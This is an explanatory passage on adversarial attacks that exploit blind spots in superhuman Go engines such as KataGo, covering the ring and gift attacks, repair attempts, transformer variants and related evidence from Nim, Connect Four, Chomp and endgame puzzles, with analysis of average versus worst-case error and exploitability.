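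The first repair, which KataGo had already adopted, was self-play from ring positions. At first 0.08% of its games started from hand-written positions based on the original attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players sent in other kinds of rings. The new networks dealt well with the old adversary, but further training was enough for it to catch up. Wang and colleagues had already continued its training against the May 2023 network and reached a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits.

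Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. Against the strongest network at the end of 2023, a newly trained ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, which had been learning from ring positions for about 17 months, another adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This adversary's rings were oblong and larger than the original ones.

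The last adversary's whole training history took about 3,700 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 9% of the roughly 41,500 days for the KataGo network. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Extra training on rings made the attack harder, but it didn't give KataGo a concept of rings that covered new shapes.

Wu attributes the poor transfer partly to the variety of rings. They differ in size, in the size and kind of any eye, in the strength of the inner group and in how many liberties each group has. Some also involve a ko or a second ring inside the first. These features combine into a huge number of situations. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them fairly well. Too little of that learning carries over to rings. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring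 that still works, and it then has no reason to look for others.

### The gift attack

One of the new adversaries didn't use rings. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, hoping to find a different attack. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits.

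They called its method the "gift attack", because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The sequence goes as follows:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the two stones now have a single shared liberty.
2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both.
3. KataGo now needs to capture the stone that did this, by playing again on the point where its first stone stood. That would recreate the board from before step 1, and the superko rule forbids it.

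The adversary sets this up where the forbidden move decides whether one of its dead groups comes back to life. In a sample game that FAR AI describes, KataGo takes an early lead and the first hundred or so moves look normal.

A human player would not offer the two stones, and could instead connect on the point where the adversary was about to capture. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even if superko didn't apply. KataGo also has an input that marks moves the superko rule currently forbids, but when KataGo makes the gift, the forbidden move is still two moves away. Like the liberty marks, this input describes the present board, and the network has to work out what comes next.

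Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. One of the two main versions of the rule forbids repeating any arrangement of stones, and the other forbids it only if the same player would also be next to move. In this sequence the other player would be next, so the recapture is legal under the second version. The choice between them almost never affects a game. The same shape is harmless when it comes up in ordinary games after a different order of moves. Wu's best guess is that KataGo learned that the shape is harmless and never learned the exception.

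The ring and gift attacks probably both exploit a pattern that is right nearly every time in training but wrong in the few cases an attacker looks for. The gift goes wrong within two or three moves, and KataGo avoids it more reliably when it searches deeper. The longer traps around rings can still work against far more search.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers repaired it by training on fixed positions, which they added when someone discovered a new attack. Tseng and colleagues also tried training the engine and an adversary against each other in turn. They began with the June 2022 network, which had not been trained on rings, and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the engine until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved engine. During the engine's training, 18% of its games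 were against a frozen copy of the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to keep it good at Go.

Each new engine, playing at 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But it rarely won 100% of its games, even though the adversaries played poor Go. The adversaries improved as well, and each could usually beat the engine it had trained on when that engine searched little.

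The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It still used a ring, but with a small group inside it. Tseng and colleagues consider the differences between these rings minor for a person. A player can defend by capturing the inner group before losing the ring, which is easy because the inner group has few liberties. The researchers estimate an amateur's chance of defending correctly at virtually 100%, which appears to be an expert judgement rather than the result of a trial with amateurs.

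An adversary that has been part of the training might have an unfair advantage or be stuck in one style, so the team also trained two new adversaries against the final engine without using any of the intermediate engines. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. It learned a ring attack on its own and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with 5% of the computation used to train the engine. KataGo lost these games by filling the last liberty of its own ring, although it could have played almost anywhere else, including several places where it could capture stones. The liberty marks show exactly when a group has only one or two liberties left, so this mistake is hard to explain as a miscount of the empty points.

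Deep search did protect the ninth engine from this adversary, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against deeper search. Nine rounds had therefore made a deep-searching engine harder to attack successfully, but hadn't removed the weakness.

The defence also made the engine worse at ordinary Go. The unrepaired June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth engine when both had 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 points by the Elo formula. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk because they valued robustness over strength, whereas KataGo's developers had kept the share of ring games low.

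The table lists the results for the repaired engines. The last column compares the computation used for the attack, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used for the engine.

| Engine | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Attack's wins | Attack's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
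| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary, ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary, ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | new adversary, ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | second new adversary, ring | 512 | 91% | 9% |

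Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the engines. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding faster ways to produce many different attacks, so that an engine can train against a much larger collection. They also suggest letting the engine keep learning while an attacker is studying it. All the engines in these tests were frozen, so each adversary could train for as long as it took to find a weakness.

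### Is the convolutional network to blame?

Wu's hypothesis relies on information moving from neighbour to neighbour, so a network without this restriction, such as a transformer, might judge rings correctly. In each transformer layer, an attention step lets every point on the board draw information directly from any other point, so the network doesn't need to pass a count along the stones of a group.

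Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, an architecture originally designed for images. They trained it from scratch by self-play, without any games from a convolutional engine. The new engine was weaker than a convolutional one given the same computing time, but it won two of three games against professionals. The team estimates that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the top humans.

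The transformer also lost to rings. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, similar to its results against ELF. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The adversary's entire training history took 4.67 times as much compute as the transformer's training, which took only 563 processor-days, though the extra training against the transformer took less than the transformer's own. A transformer trained for as long as KataGo might do better, and the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem. The experiment does show that a strong engine can have the weakness without any convolutional layers, which counts against the part of Wu's hypothesis that depends on convolution. His broader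 idea, that the network learns a shortcut because rings are rare, could still be right, since a transformer can also learn a shortcut that fails on loops.

A mixed design did better in a different test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, Academia Sinica, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Convolutional blocks are good at local shapes, and the attention in transformer blocks can connect distant parts of the board. In trials on a 9 by 9 board against a set of KataGo networks, a pure transformer won about 40% of games, a purely convolutional network 55%, and the best mixture 61%.

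For the 19 by 19 board, they trained two networks of ten blocks each, one purely convolutional and one with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They then took 24 games from Wang and colleagues in which the original adversary had lured KataGo into building a ring. In one test, the networks predicted who would own the stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network.

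For comparison, a network that answered 0 for every stone, meaning it couldn't tell, would have an error of 1. If the average covers the stones of the ring, as errors this large suggest, the convolutional network was often confidently wrong. The mixed network was much better, but on average no better than always answering 0. It may have judged some rings correctly and others badly.

In the other test, both networks played on against the original adversary from the ring positions in the 24 games, 30 times from each. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of the games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Neither network had received special training on rings, so the difference is good evidence that network design affects how badly an engine misjudges rings.

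The result is much weaker evidence of a lasting repair. All 720 games began from 24 positions that one adversary had reached against one engine, and repeating games from the same position reveals little about other kinds of ring. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. KataGo's seeded networks had also done well against the original adversary, then lost to new ones. An engine that still loses about a quarter of these positions to an old attack would probably lose more to one designed against it, although nobody has measured this for ResTNet.

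### Playing only against itself

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and thought self-play was a likely remaining cause. If the network playing both sides rates a ring as safe, it has no reason to defend the ring as one player or attack it as the other. The ring survives, and the game's result appears to confirm the rating. Random noise in move choice occasionally breaks this pattern, but it is unlikely to produce a capture that needs several precise moves.

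This account explains how the error survives so much training, but the experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that self-play isn't necessary for it. They trained two large Go networks on a million games between strong amateurs and professionals on the Tygem server. People know that rings can die, and they attack and defend them accordingly, yet the convolutional network still lost to the ring attack 70% of the time. Large rings are also rare in human games, so the simplest factor common to both kinds of training is a shortage of examples. The comparison isn't perfect, because these networks are smaller and weaker than KataGo's best and might misjudge many other unusual positions.

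The two causes can also work together, since rings are rare in self-play games and, when a ring does occur, mistakes about it go unpunished. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a population of different opponents, or using the methods behind DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego. Both approaches aim at strategies that are hard to exploit. The researchers haven't yet tried either on a strong Go engine, so it is unknown whether these methods would find the ring attack by themselves and how much computation that would take.

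### KataGo's move to transformers

KataGo began moving to transformer networks in 2026. Its May release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added experimental tools for training transformers, but the engine couldn't yet use the resulting networks. According to the update log of KataGo's public training run, the first official version to support them followed on 29 July. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. On 25 August they announced that self-play would shortly switch to them. By 15 September the developers thought training problems were holding the new networks back, and they were testing fixes.

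The log contains nothing about rings, and nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against ring attacks. Their greater strength doesn't show that they can resist these attacks, because KataGo also became stronger between May 2023 and May 2024 and remained vulnerable. The two earlier experiments with attention had different results. The pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost to a freshly trained adversary, while ResTNet resisted an old one fairly well. The new KataGo networks are also much larger than either and were trained for much longer. Running the 2022 adversary against them would be quick, but a win for KataGo would reveal little, because its networks have trained on ring positions since that year. It would be more informative to train a new adversary against one of the transformers and record its win rate at several search depths, along with the computation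 it needed.

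## Ladders, Nim and other positions with a known right answer

The evidence on rings depends partly on expert players' judgments about which moves would have saved a group. In some other positions, a proof, an exhaustive search or a short rule gives the right answer. Engines make mistakes in those positions too, so their errors are not limited to rings.

If an engine gets a position wrong that a short rule settles, it lacks the rule or applies it unreliably. A mistake in a position that can be solved only by long calculation shows merely that the engine isn't perfect, and a strong human might well make it too.

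### Ladders

A ladder begins when a stone has two liberties and the attacker fills one of them. The defender can escape only by adding a stone on the other. The chain then has two liberties again, the attacker fills one, and the pattern repeats as the chain zigzags diagonally across the board. If the chain reaches the edge, the attacker captures every stone in it. If it first meets another of the defender's stones, it connects and escapes, and the attacker usually ends up badly overextended.

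Neither side has any real choice in a ladder, so a beginner can read one by tracing its path with a finger and looking for a defending stone. But the sequence may take dozens of moves, and a single stone in the opposite corner can reverse the result. In a convolutional network, the far corner affects the judgement only in the later layers. Search has to follow the ladder to the end. If that takes 40 moves and the forced move gets 90% of the visits at each step, only about 1.5% of the visits reach the end. At 60%, about one in 750 million does.

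ELF OpenGo had this weakness despite its perfect record against professionals. Facebook AI (2019) wrote that the engine "never fully masters" ladders, while human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. It added that the same was true of AlphaZero, which had learned ladder moves late in training. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) was released with a set of difficult ladders for testing. The researchers behind the ring attack describe the same weakness in many engines. It is worst early in training and with little search, but it still occurs at thousands of playouts a move.

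KataGo avoids the problem because Wu included ladder marks in its input, so its good play in ladders isn't evidence that its network could have learned to read ladders without the marks. KataGo's developers also fixed its play in some very complicated openings by hand, adding a large collection of variations to its training. Such fixes work only for weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

Two studies used probes, simple models that learn to predict a concept from a network's activations, to test whether those activations contain information about ladders. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tried to predict the terms that human commentators had used about a position. Of four terms for patterns of stones, "ladder" was by far the hardest to predict. One of the study's two networks had learned only by imitating recorded games, and it often misplayed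 ladders.

Ju and colleagues tested ladders more directly. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half of which the defender could escape. They froze their two ten-block Go networks and trained a small added output to predict, from each network's internal activations, whether the defender escapes. On a separate set of 166,500 ladders, it was right 59.15% of the time for the purely convolutional network and 80.01% for ResTNet, which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks.

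The convolutional network scored 59.15%, where guessing would give 50%, so it carried little usable information about ladders. The test also counted every undecided answer as wrong, so that score reflects uncertainty as well as errors. The rise to 80.01% suggests that much of what the convolutional network lacked was information from across the board, though the mixed network still got one ladder in five wrong. The test allowed no search, so these figures aren't error rates for a full engine.

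Reading a ladder takes calculation, but the procedure is short. The player follows the forced moves until the chain reaches the edge or a friendly stone. An engine that misreads ladders therefore lacks a rule that beginners know.

### A position KataGo loses to itself

The ring attack researchers also composed a position by hand that tests an even simpler rule. Black's stones stand in several separate columns, with a large white group to their right. If Black connects all the columns, they enclose the white group, and Black captures it and wins. Black moves first and can always do this. White needs two moves in the same gap between black groups to break through, so whenever White plays in a gap, Black closes it at once. Whenever White plays elsewhere, Black closes any gap still open.

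When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers suspect that the length of the task is the problem, because one missed reply loses the game. If Black had to make 20 replies and got each one wrong 2.5% of the time, it would lose about 40% of the games. KataGo may therefore reply correctly nearly every time, but a person who has noticed the rule needs no calculation and has no reason to miss a reply. The position looks nothing like a normal game, so this result has little bearing on KataGo's ordinary strength.

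### Nim

Nim has a complete solution that fits in a few lines. Players take turns removing tokens from heaps, as many as they like but from only one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last token wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. Here is the position with heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
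| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise the player to move wins. Mathematicians write this count as an exclusive or (XOR), or nim-sum, with a 1 for each odd column:

$$3 \oplus 4 \oplus 5 = 2$$

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win. Taking two tokens from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even, and no other move does this. Any move the opponent makes changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. The empty board has even columns, so the player who keeps making them even takes the last token.

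The rule depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn. If one heap is hidden, the others give almost no clue to who is winning, whereas half of a Go board usually gives a fair hint. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim to see how well it could learn the game through self-play. The starting heaps were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with heaps of 11 and 13 added for the larger versions. They compared the program's value output with the provably correct result.

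| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

In Nim with seven heaps, the value output was no better than a coin toss and the policy output was hardly better than a random choice. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for a long time before levelling off. A program can raise this kind of rating without learning the rule, because it only has to beat its earlier versions.

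Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into positions it knows. An "expert" finds the best move in any position that can arise. They illustrate the difference with a game of Nim that has one heap of two tokens and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, because every later move removes a single token and neither player can make a mistake. A champion needs to know only that first move, while an expert must also know how to play when the heap of two is beside any number of heaps of one, taking two tokens if that number is even and one if it is odd.

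The five-heap program did much better at the start of the game than later. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the nine, but the program gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. After about 4.2 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

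Two control experiments support the view that parity is the obstacle. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural network with a lookup table with a separate entry for each position. On five heaps the table reached about 80% accuracy and chose moves about twice as accurately as the network, though its value estimates were no better. In the other, they kept the network and the five heaps but gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one token at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

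The networks were small, with a single recurrent layer of 128 units, and the search ran at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis say they didn't set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. A larger network with more training might do better on seven heaps. But their results show that self-play can produce a player that improves steadily without finding a rule a child could apply with pencil and paper.

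Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved a stronger result about a narrower class of networks, in which the number of layers and the range of weights and thresholds stay fixed as the board grows. A unit in such a network can respond to a few decisive inputs but can't count an unlimited number of them, so no network of this class can play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, some of which can compute parity with only a few layers but have difficulty learning the rule.

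Knowing the previous position can remove the need to recount the whole board. If a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with every column even, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 1, only the fours column has changed. The player can make it even again by removing the heap of 4. Riis trained networks on a million such examples with 20 heaps. A network that saw both the current and previous boards learned to reply correctly, but one that saw only the current board did poorly.

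Parity also matters in chess endgames, where a player may need exactly one spare move. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position whose pawn moves work like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on AlphaZero's method. Its policy output gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, but its value output rated the winning move correctly, and a search of a few positions found it. In a real game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, and still missed it after examining more than a million positions. The missed checkmate is a failure of calculation, since no simple rule identifies a mate in five.

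### Connect Four and Chomp

An engine can be superhuman without being perfect, which would mean choosing an optimal move in every legal position. When researchers solved the board game Awari, the two top programs, which people had assumed were nearly perfect, turned out to have chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, as recounted in *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025).

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with an oracle, a program that gives the provably correct move, in two games small enough for an oracle to exist. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a rectangular grid and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

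The Connect Four oracle calculates the exact result of every move. The Chomp oracle gives each position the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that no position one move away has. A position numbered zero is lost for the player to move, so the winning moves are those that leave the opponent on zero.

Kong and colleagues trained a plain AlphaZero-style program and a second version with an extra loss term that pushed the policy output towards moves the oracle marked as optimal. The search and the value training stayed the same. Each version then played 60 games against itself in each setting, and the oracle checked every move made in a position where it could identify a best move. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 34 to 56 positions that the researchers reached by random moves.

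| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the oracle | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | with oracle | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | with oracle | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
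| Connect Four | with oracle | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |

Help from the oracle also delayed the first mistake in Connect Four from about the first or second move to about the sixth. On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, the program with this help played perfectly from the starting position but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions, so in Zhou and Riis's terms it behaved like a champion but not an expert.

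The games also show how self-play can teach a program to misjudge positions. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the oracle rated as lost, the plain program went on to win because its opponent, the same program, failed to take advantage. Training would label each of those positions a win. The same mechanism may have preserved KataGo's misjudgement of rings, and in Connect Four the researchers could count how often it happened.

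On square Chomp boards, which have a simple winning rule, the plain program made no mistakes in the sample games. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. The program's recorded moves follow this rule exactly. But on a 9 by 9 board only 81 positions can arise after that first move, few enough to memorise, so we can't tell from these games whether the program learned the rule or just the positions.

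No one knows a comparable rule for rectangular boards. On the 10 by 11 board, just one of the 110 possible first moves wins. Missing it is a failure of hard calculation, as are most of the errors in Connect Four, where the right column can depend on what happens many moves later. These programs learned from only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. Kong and colleagues judged them mainly by agreement with the oracle, not by matches against strong players, so the results don't describe superhuman engines. But they show that self-play can level off well short of perfect play, even in a small game.

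### Endgame puzzles and life-and-death problems

Husna and Müller tested KataGo against exact answers to 22 endgame puzzles from a book by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and a few small areas remain. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver splits the position into independent areas, works out the value of a move in each, and combines the results.

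A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58.2% of the puzzles without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. The success rate rose with more search at first, then fell in tests of up to 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move at about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were so close that the choice between them was partly luck.

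KataGo did much better on easier positions. Again with 100 visits, it chose correctly in 98.3% of 126 positions taken from perfectly played endgames. With 500 visits, it kept the win in 90.8% of games played out from such positions against the solver.

Many of its errors involved long corridors, which are narrow lanes of empty points that the opponent can enter from one end. Suppose White can enter a black corridor with two empty points. Black keeps one point by blocking the entrance and none if White enters, so the corridor is worth half a point on average, and a move there gains half a point. With three empty points, Black keeps two points by blocking. If White enters, Black is left with a corridor of two empty points, which is worth half a point. The average is 1¼, so a move gains ¾ of a point. With four and five empty points, a move gains ⅞ and 15/16 of a point.

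A player should normally start with the longest corridor, but its advantage over the next one halves with each extra point of length. Husna and Müller conclude that the network hasn't learned the correct relative values and often favors a simple capture that is worth slightly less. Such small differences rarely decide a game, so training gave the network little pressure to learn them. In 345 easier positions where one value was clearly the highest, KataGo always found a winning move with 100 visits, but chose the most valuable one only 73.8% of the time. KataGo is missing an exact rule for single corridors, but a whole puzzle combines many areas with nearly equal values, which is hard for people to calculate too.

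Human experts also miss answers that an exact solver finds. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, ran solvers on 106 problems from a dictionary by the Go grandmaster Cho Chikun and solved 83 of them. In each problem, the player must find a way for a group to live. For one problem, the book gives only one correct first move and describes it as difficult to find. The solver proved that a different first move also works. The small neural network that guided the solver misjudged the first two moves of both solutions but was right from the third move on.

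## How a high win rate hides a missing concept

An engine can misjudge rings or long corridors and still win nearly all its games, because a win rate is an average over the positions that come up in play. Training lowers the engine's average error over similar positions. If a concept matters in very few of them, lacking it barely affects the win rate or the average error, however badly the engine plays when it needs the concept.

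### Average error and worst-case error

Let $\ell_\theta(s)$ be the network's error in position *s*, for example the squared gap between its value output and the game's result. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of training positions that are *s*. Training lowers the average error:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\,[\ell_\theta(s)] = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the positions that self-play visits, each counted as often as it occurs. The worst-case error is the largest error in any legal position, whether or not self-play ever reaches it:

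$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{s\ \text{legal}}\ \ell_\theta(s)$$

A position that self-play never visits has *d*(*s*) = 0. It adds nothing to the average, but it can set the maximum by itself.

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average error fastest:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{avg}} = -\sum_s d(s)\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(s)$$

Each position's influence on the step is proportional to its frequency *d*(*s*), so a position that occurs a thousandth as often has a thousandth of the influence, other things being equal.

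Suppose a ring that will die appears in one self-play game in 10,000 and stays on the board for half of that game. Such positions make up one in 20,000. If the network gives the ring's owner a 99% chance of winning (a value output of 0.98) and the owner loses, the squared error is 3.92. Rings therefore add about 0.0002 to the average error. If the average error elsewhere is 0.5, reducing it by 0.04% lowers the overall average as much as judging every ring perfectly. The training pressure to fix this error is weaker still, because self-play opponents sometimes fail to punish mistakes about rings.

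*Learning to Play* credits the stability of self-play partly to the very large number of games, which widens the range of positions, and to tree search, which improves their quality. But 57 million games of 250 moves contain about 14 billion positions, out of roughly 10<sup>172</sup> in Go, so the network has to generalise to nearly every position it evaluates. The engine's own moves also determine *d*(*s*), and Kong and colleagues warn that early mistakes can distort the whole distribution of self-play games.

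### Errors where training rarely goes

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check this account in every legal position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained an AlphaZero program on the game, and it played optimally in 1,000 test matches against a perfect opponent. They then compared the program's value output with the true result of each position and found some squared errors above 3.5, out of a maximum of 4. In those positions the network confidently predicted a loss for the side that was winning, or a win for the side that was losing.

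The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. Often the policy output still chose the winning move while the value output predicted defeat, and search hid the contradiction. The game has only a few thousand positions, so limited network capacity is unlikely to have caused the errors.

The first adversary of Wang and colleagues, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early, provides similar evidence from Go. After its final move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The mean squared error of its predictions was 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's predictions one move before its last. The adversary's network was much smaller but, unlike KataGo's, had trained on these positions.

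Self-play can also stop producing some positions as training continues. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent to beat DeepMind's own copy of AlphaZero at Go. In their example, the opponent waited until the board was almost full before passing. AlphaZero passed too, with its value output rating the pass as a certain win, and lost. The researchers' best guess is that self-play had produced such boards only at the very start of training, so the network later lost the ability to predict their outcomes.

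### What a rare weakness costs in rating points

Suppose two engines are equally strong except that one of them ends up with a fatal ring in one game in 10,000. It would have won half of those games and now loses them all, so its expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.49995. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

$$\Delta R = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.49995}{0.50005} \approx -0.03$$

This drop in win rate is too small to show up on any rating list. Chance alone shifts the share of wins in *n* games by about 0.5/√*n*, so the drop would be twice the usual chance variation only after about 400 million games, seven times as many as KataGo had trained on by June 2022.

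An opponent who knows how to create the ring makes it appear more often. In the table, the opponent is assumed to be otherwise exactly as strong as the engine.

| Games with a fatal ring | Engine's expected score | Rating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.995% | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 191 |
| 95 in 100 | 2.5% | 636 |

The engine is the same in every row. The ring adversary plays far worse than KataGo elsewhere on the board, but that matters little when it gets its ring in nearly every game.

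### Giving rare positions more weight

Developers can also raise the frequency themselves by starting self-play games from chosen positions. KataGo already starts some games from slightly altered positions from earlier games, but these positions stay close to its normal play. Starting from random legal positions would cover much more of the game, though Grupen and colleagues note that this doesn't scale to more complex games.

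In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) tested Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that starts many games from positions it saved during earlier games or searches. Ordinary self-play always starts from the opening position, and in Connect Four, games often end before reaching positions deep in the game. Go-Exploit's value output predicted results better than AlphaZero's and over a wider range of positions.

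Go-Exploit picks its saved positions at random, and late in training the network already handles most of them. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead favoured positions with high "regret", the average squared gap, from that position onward, between the search's value estimates and the game's final result. When they continued training a strong 9 by 9 Go network, this method raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training and Go-Exploit brought no improvement.

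This is good evidence that the choice of positions limits what a nearly finished network learns. It is weaker evidence about rings, because the original adversary could build them only on boards of at least 12 by 12. Regret also stays low if both sides misjudge a ring and neither side captures it.

### Shortcuts

Two years before the attack on KataGo, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) described a similar failure in many other networks. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network learns to use position and ignore shape. It still classifies new pictures correctly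 if they have the same layout, so testing on them doesn't reveal the shortcut. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network did no better than guessing.

An estimate of a group's safety that is right for nearly every group but wrong for rings is a shortcut in this sense. The training pictures of stars and moons fit both rules equally well, but self-play produces some rings, so the wrong rule does worse there, though only by about 0.0002 in the example above.

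Geirhos and colleagues also warn that making a dataset larger rarely removes shortcuts on its own. More self-play of the same kind produces more rings, but rings still make up the same share of the training data.

The rarity of rings can explain why ordinary training did not correct KataGo's error, but it does not explain later results. In the nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues, rings were no longer rare, yet the engine still lost to new kinds of rings. The narrow repairs suggest that the extra training replaced one shortcut with several others, each good enough for the rings then in the training games.

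Geirhos and colleagues recommend caution about crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the same result. In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by colour, until researchers controlled for smell and found that the rats had been smelling the paint. KataGo's success in ordinary capturing races is ambiguous in the same way, because a general method and a shortcut that fails on loops would both win nearly all of them.

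### Exploitability

Game theorists measure worst-case play by exploitability. Let *u*(π, σ) be engine π's expected score against opponent σ, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and each side playing Black half the time. A perfect player scores at least ½ against anyone. The exploitability of π is the gap between that guarantee and π's result against its worst possible opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma}\, u(\pi,\sigma)$$

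The opponent that achieves the minimum is the best response to π. A perfect engine has exploitability 0, and an engine that always resigns has ½. The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo scored 0.027 and its exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47. The exact value is unknown because nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go.

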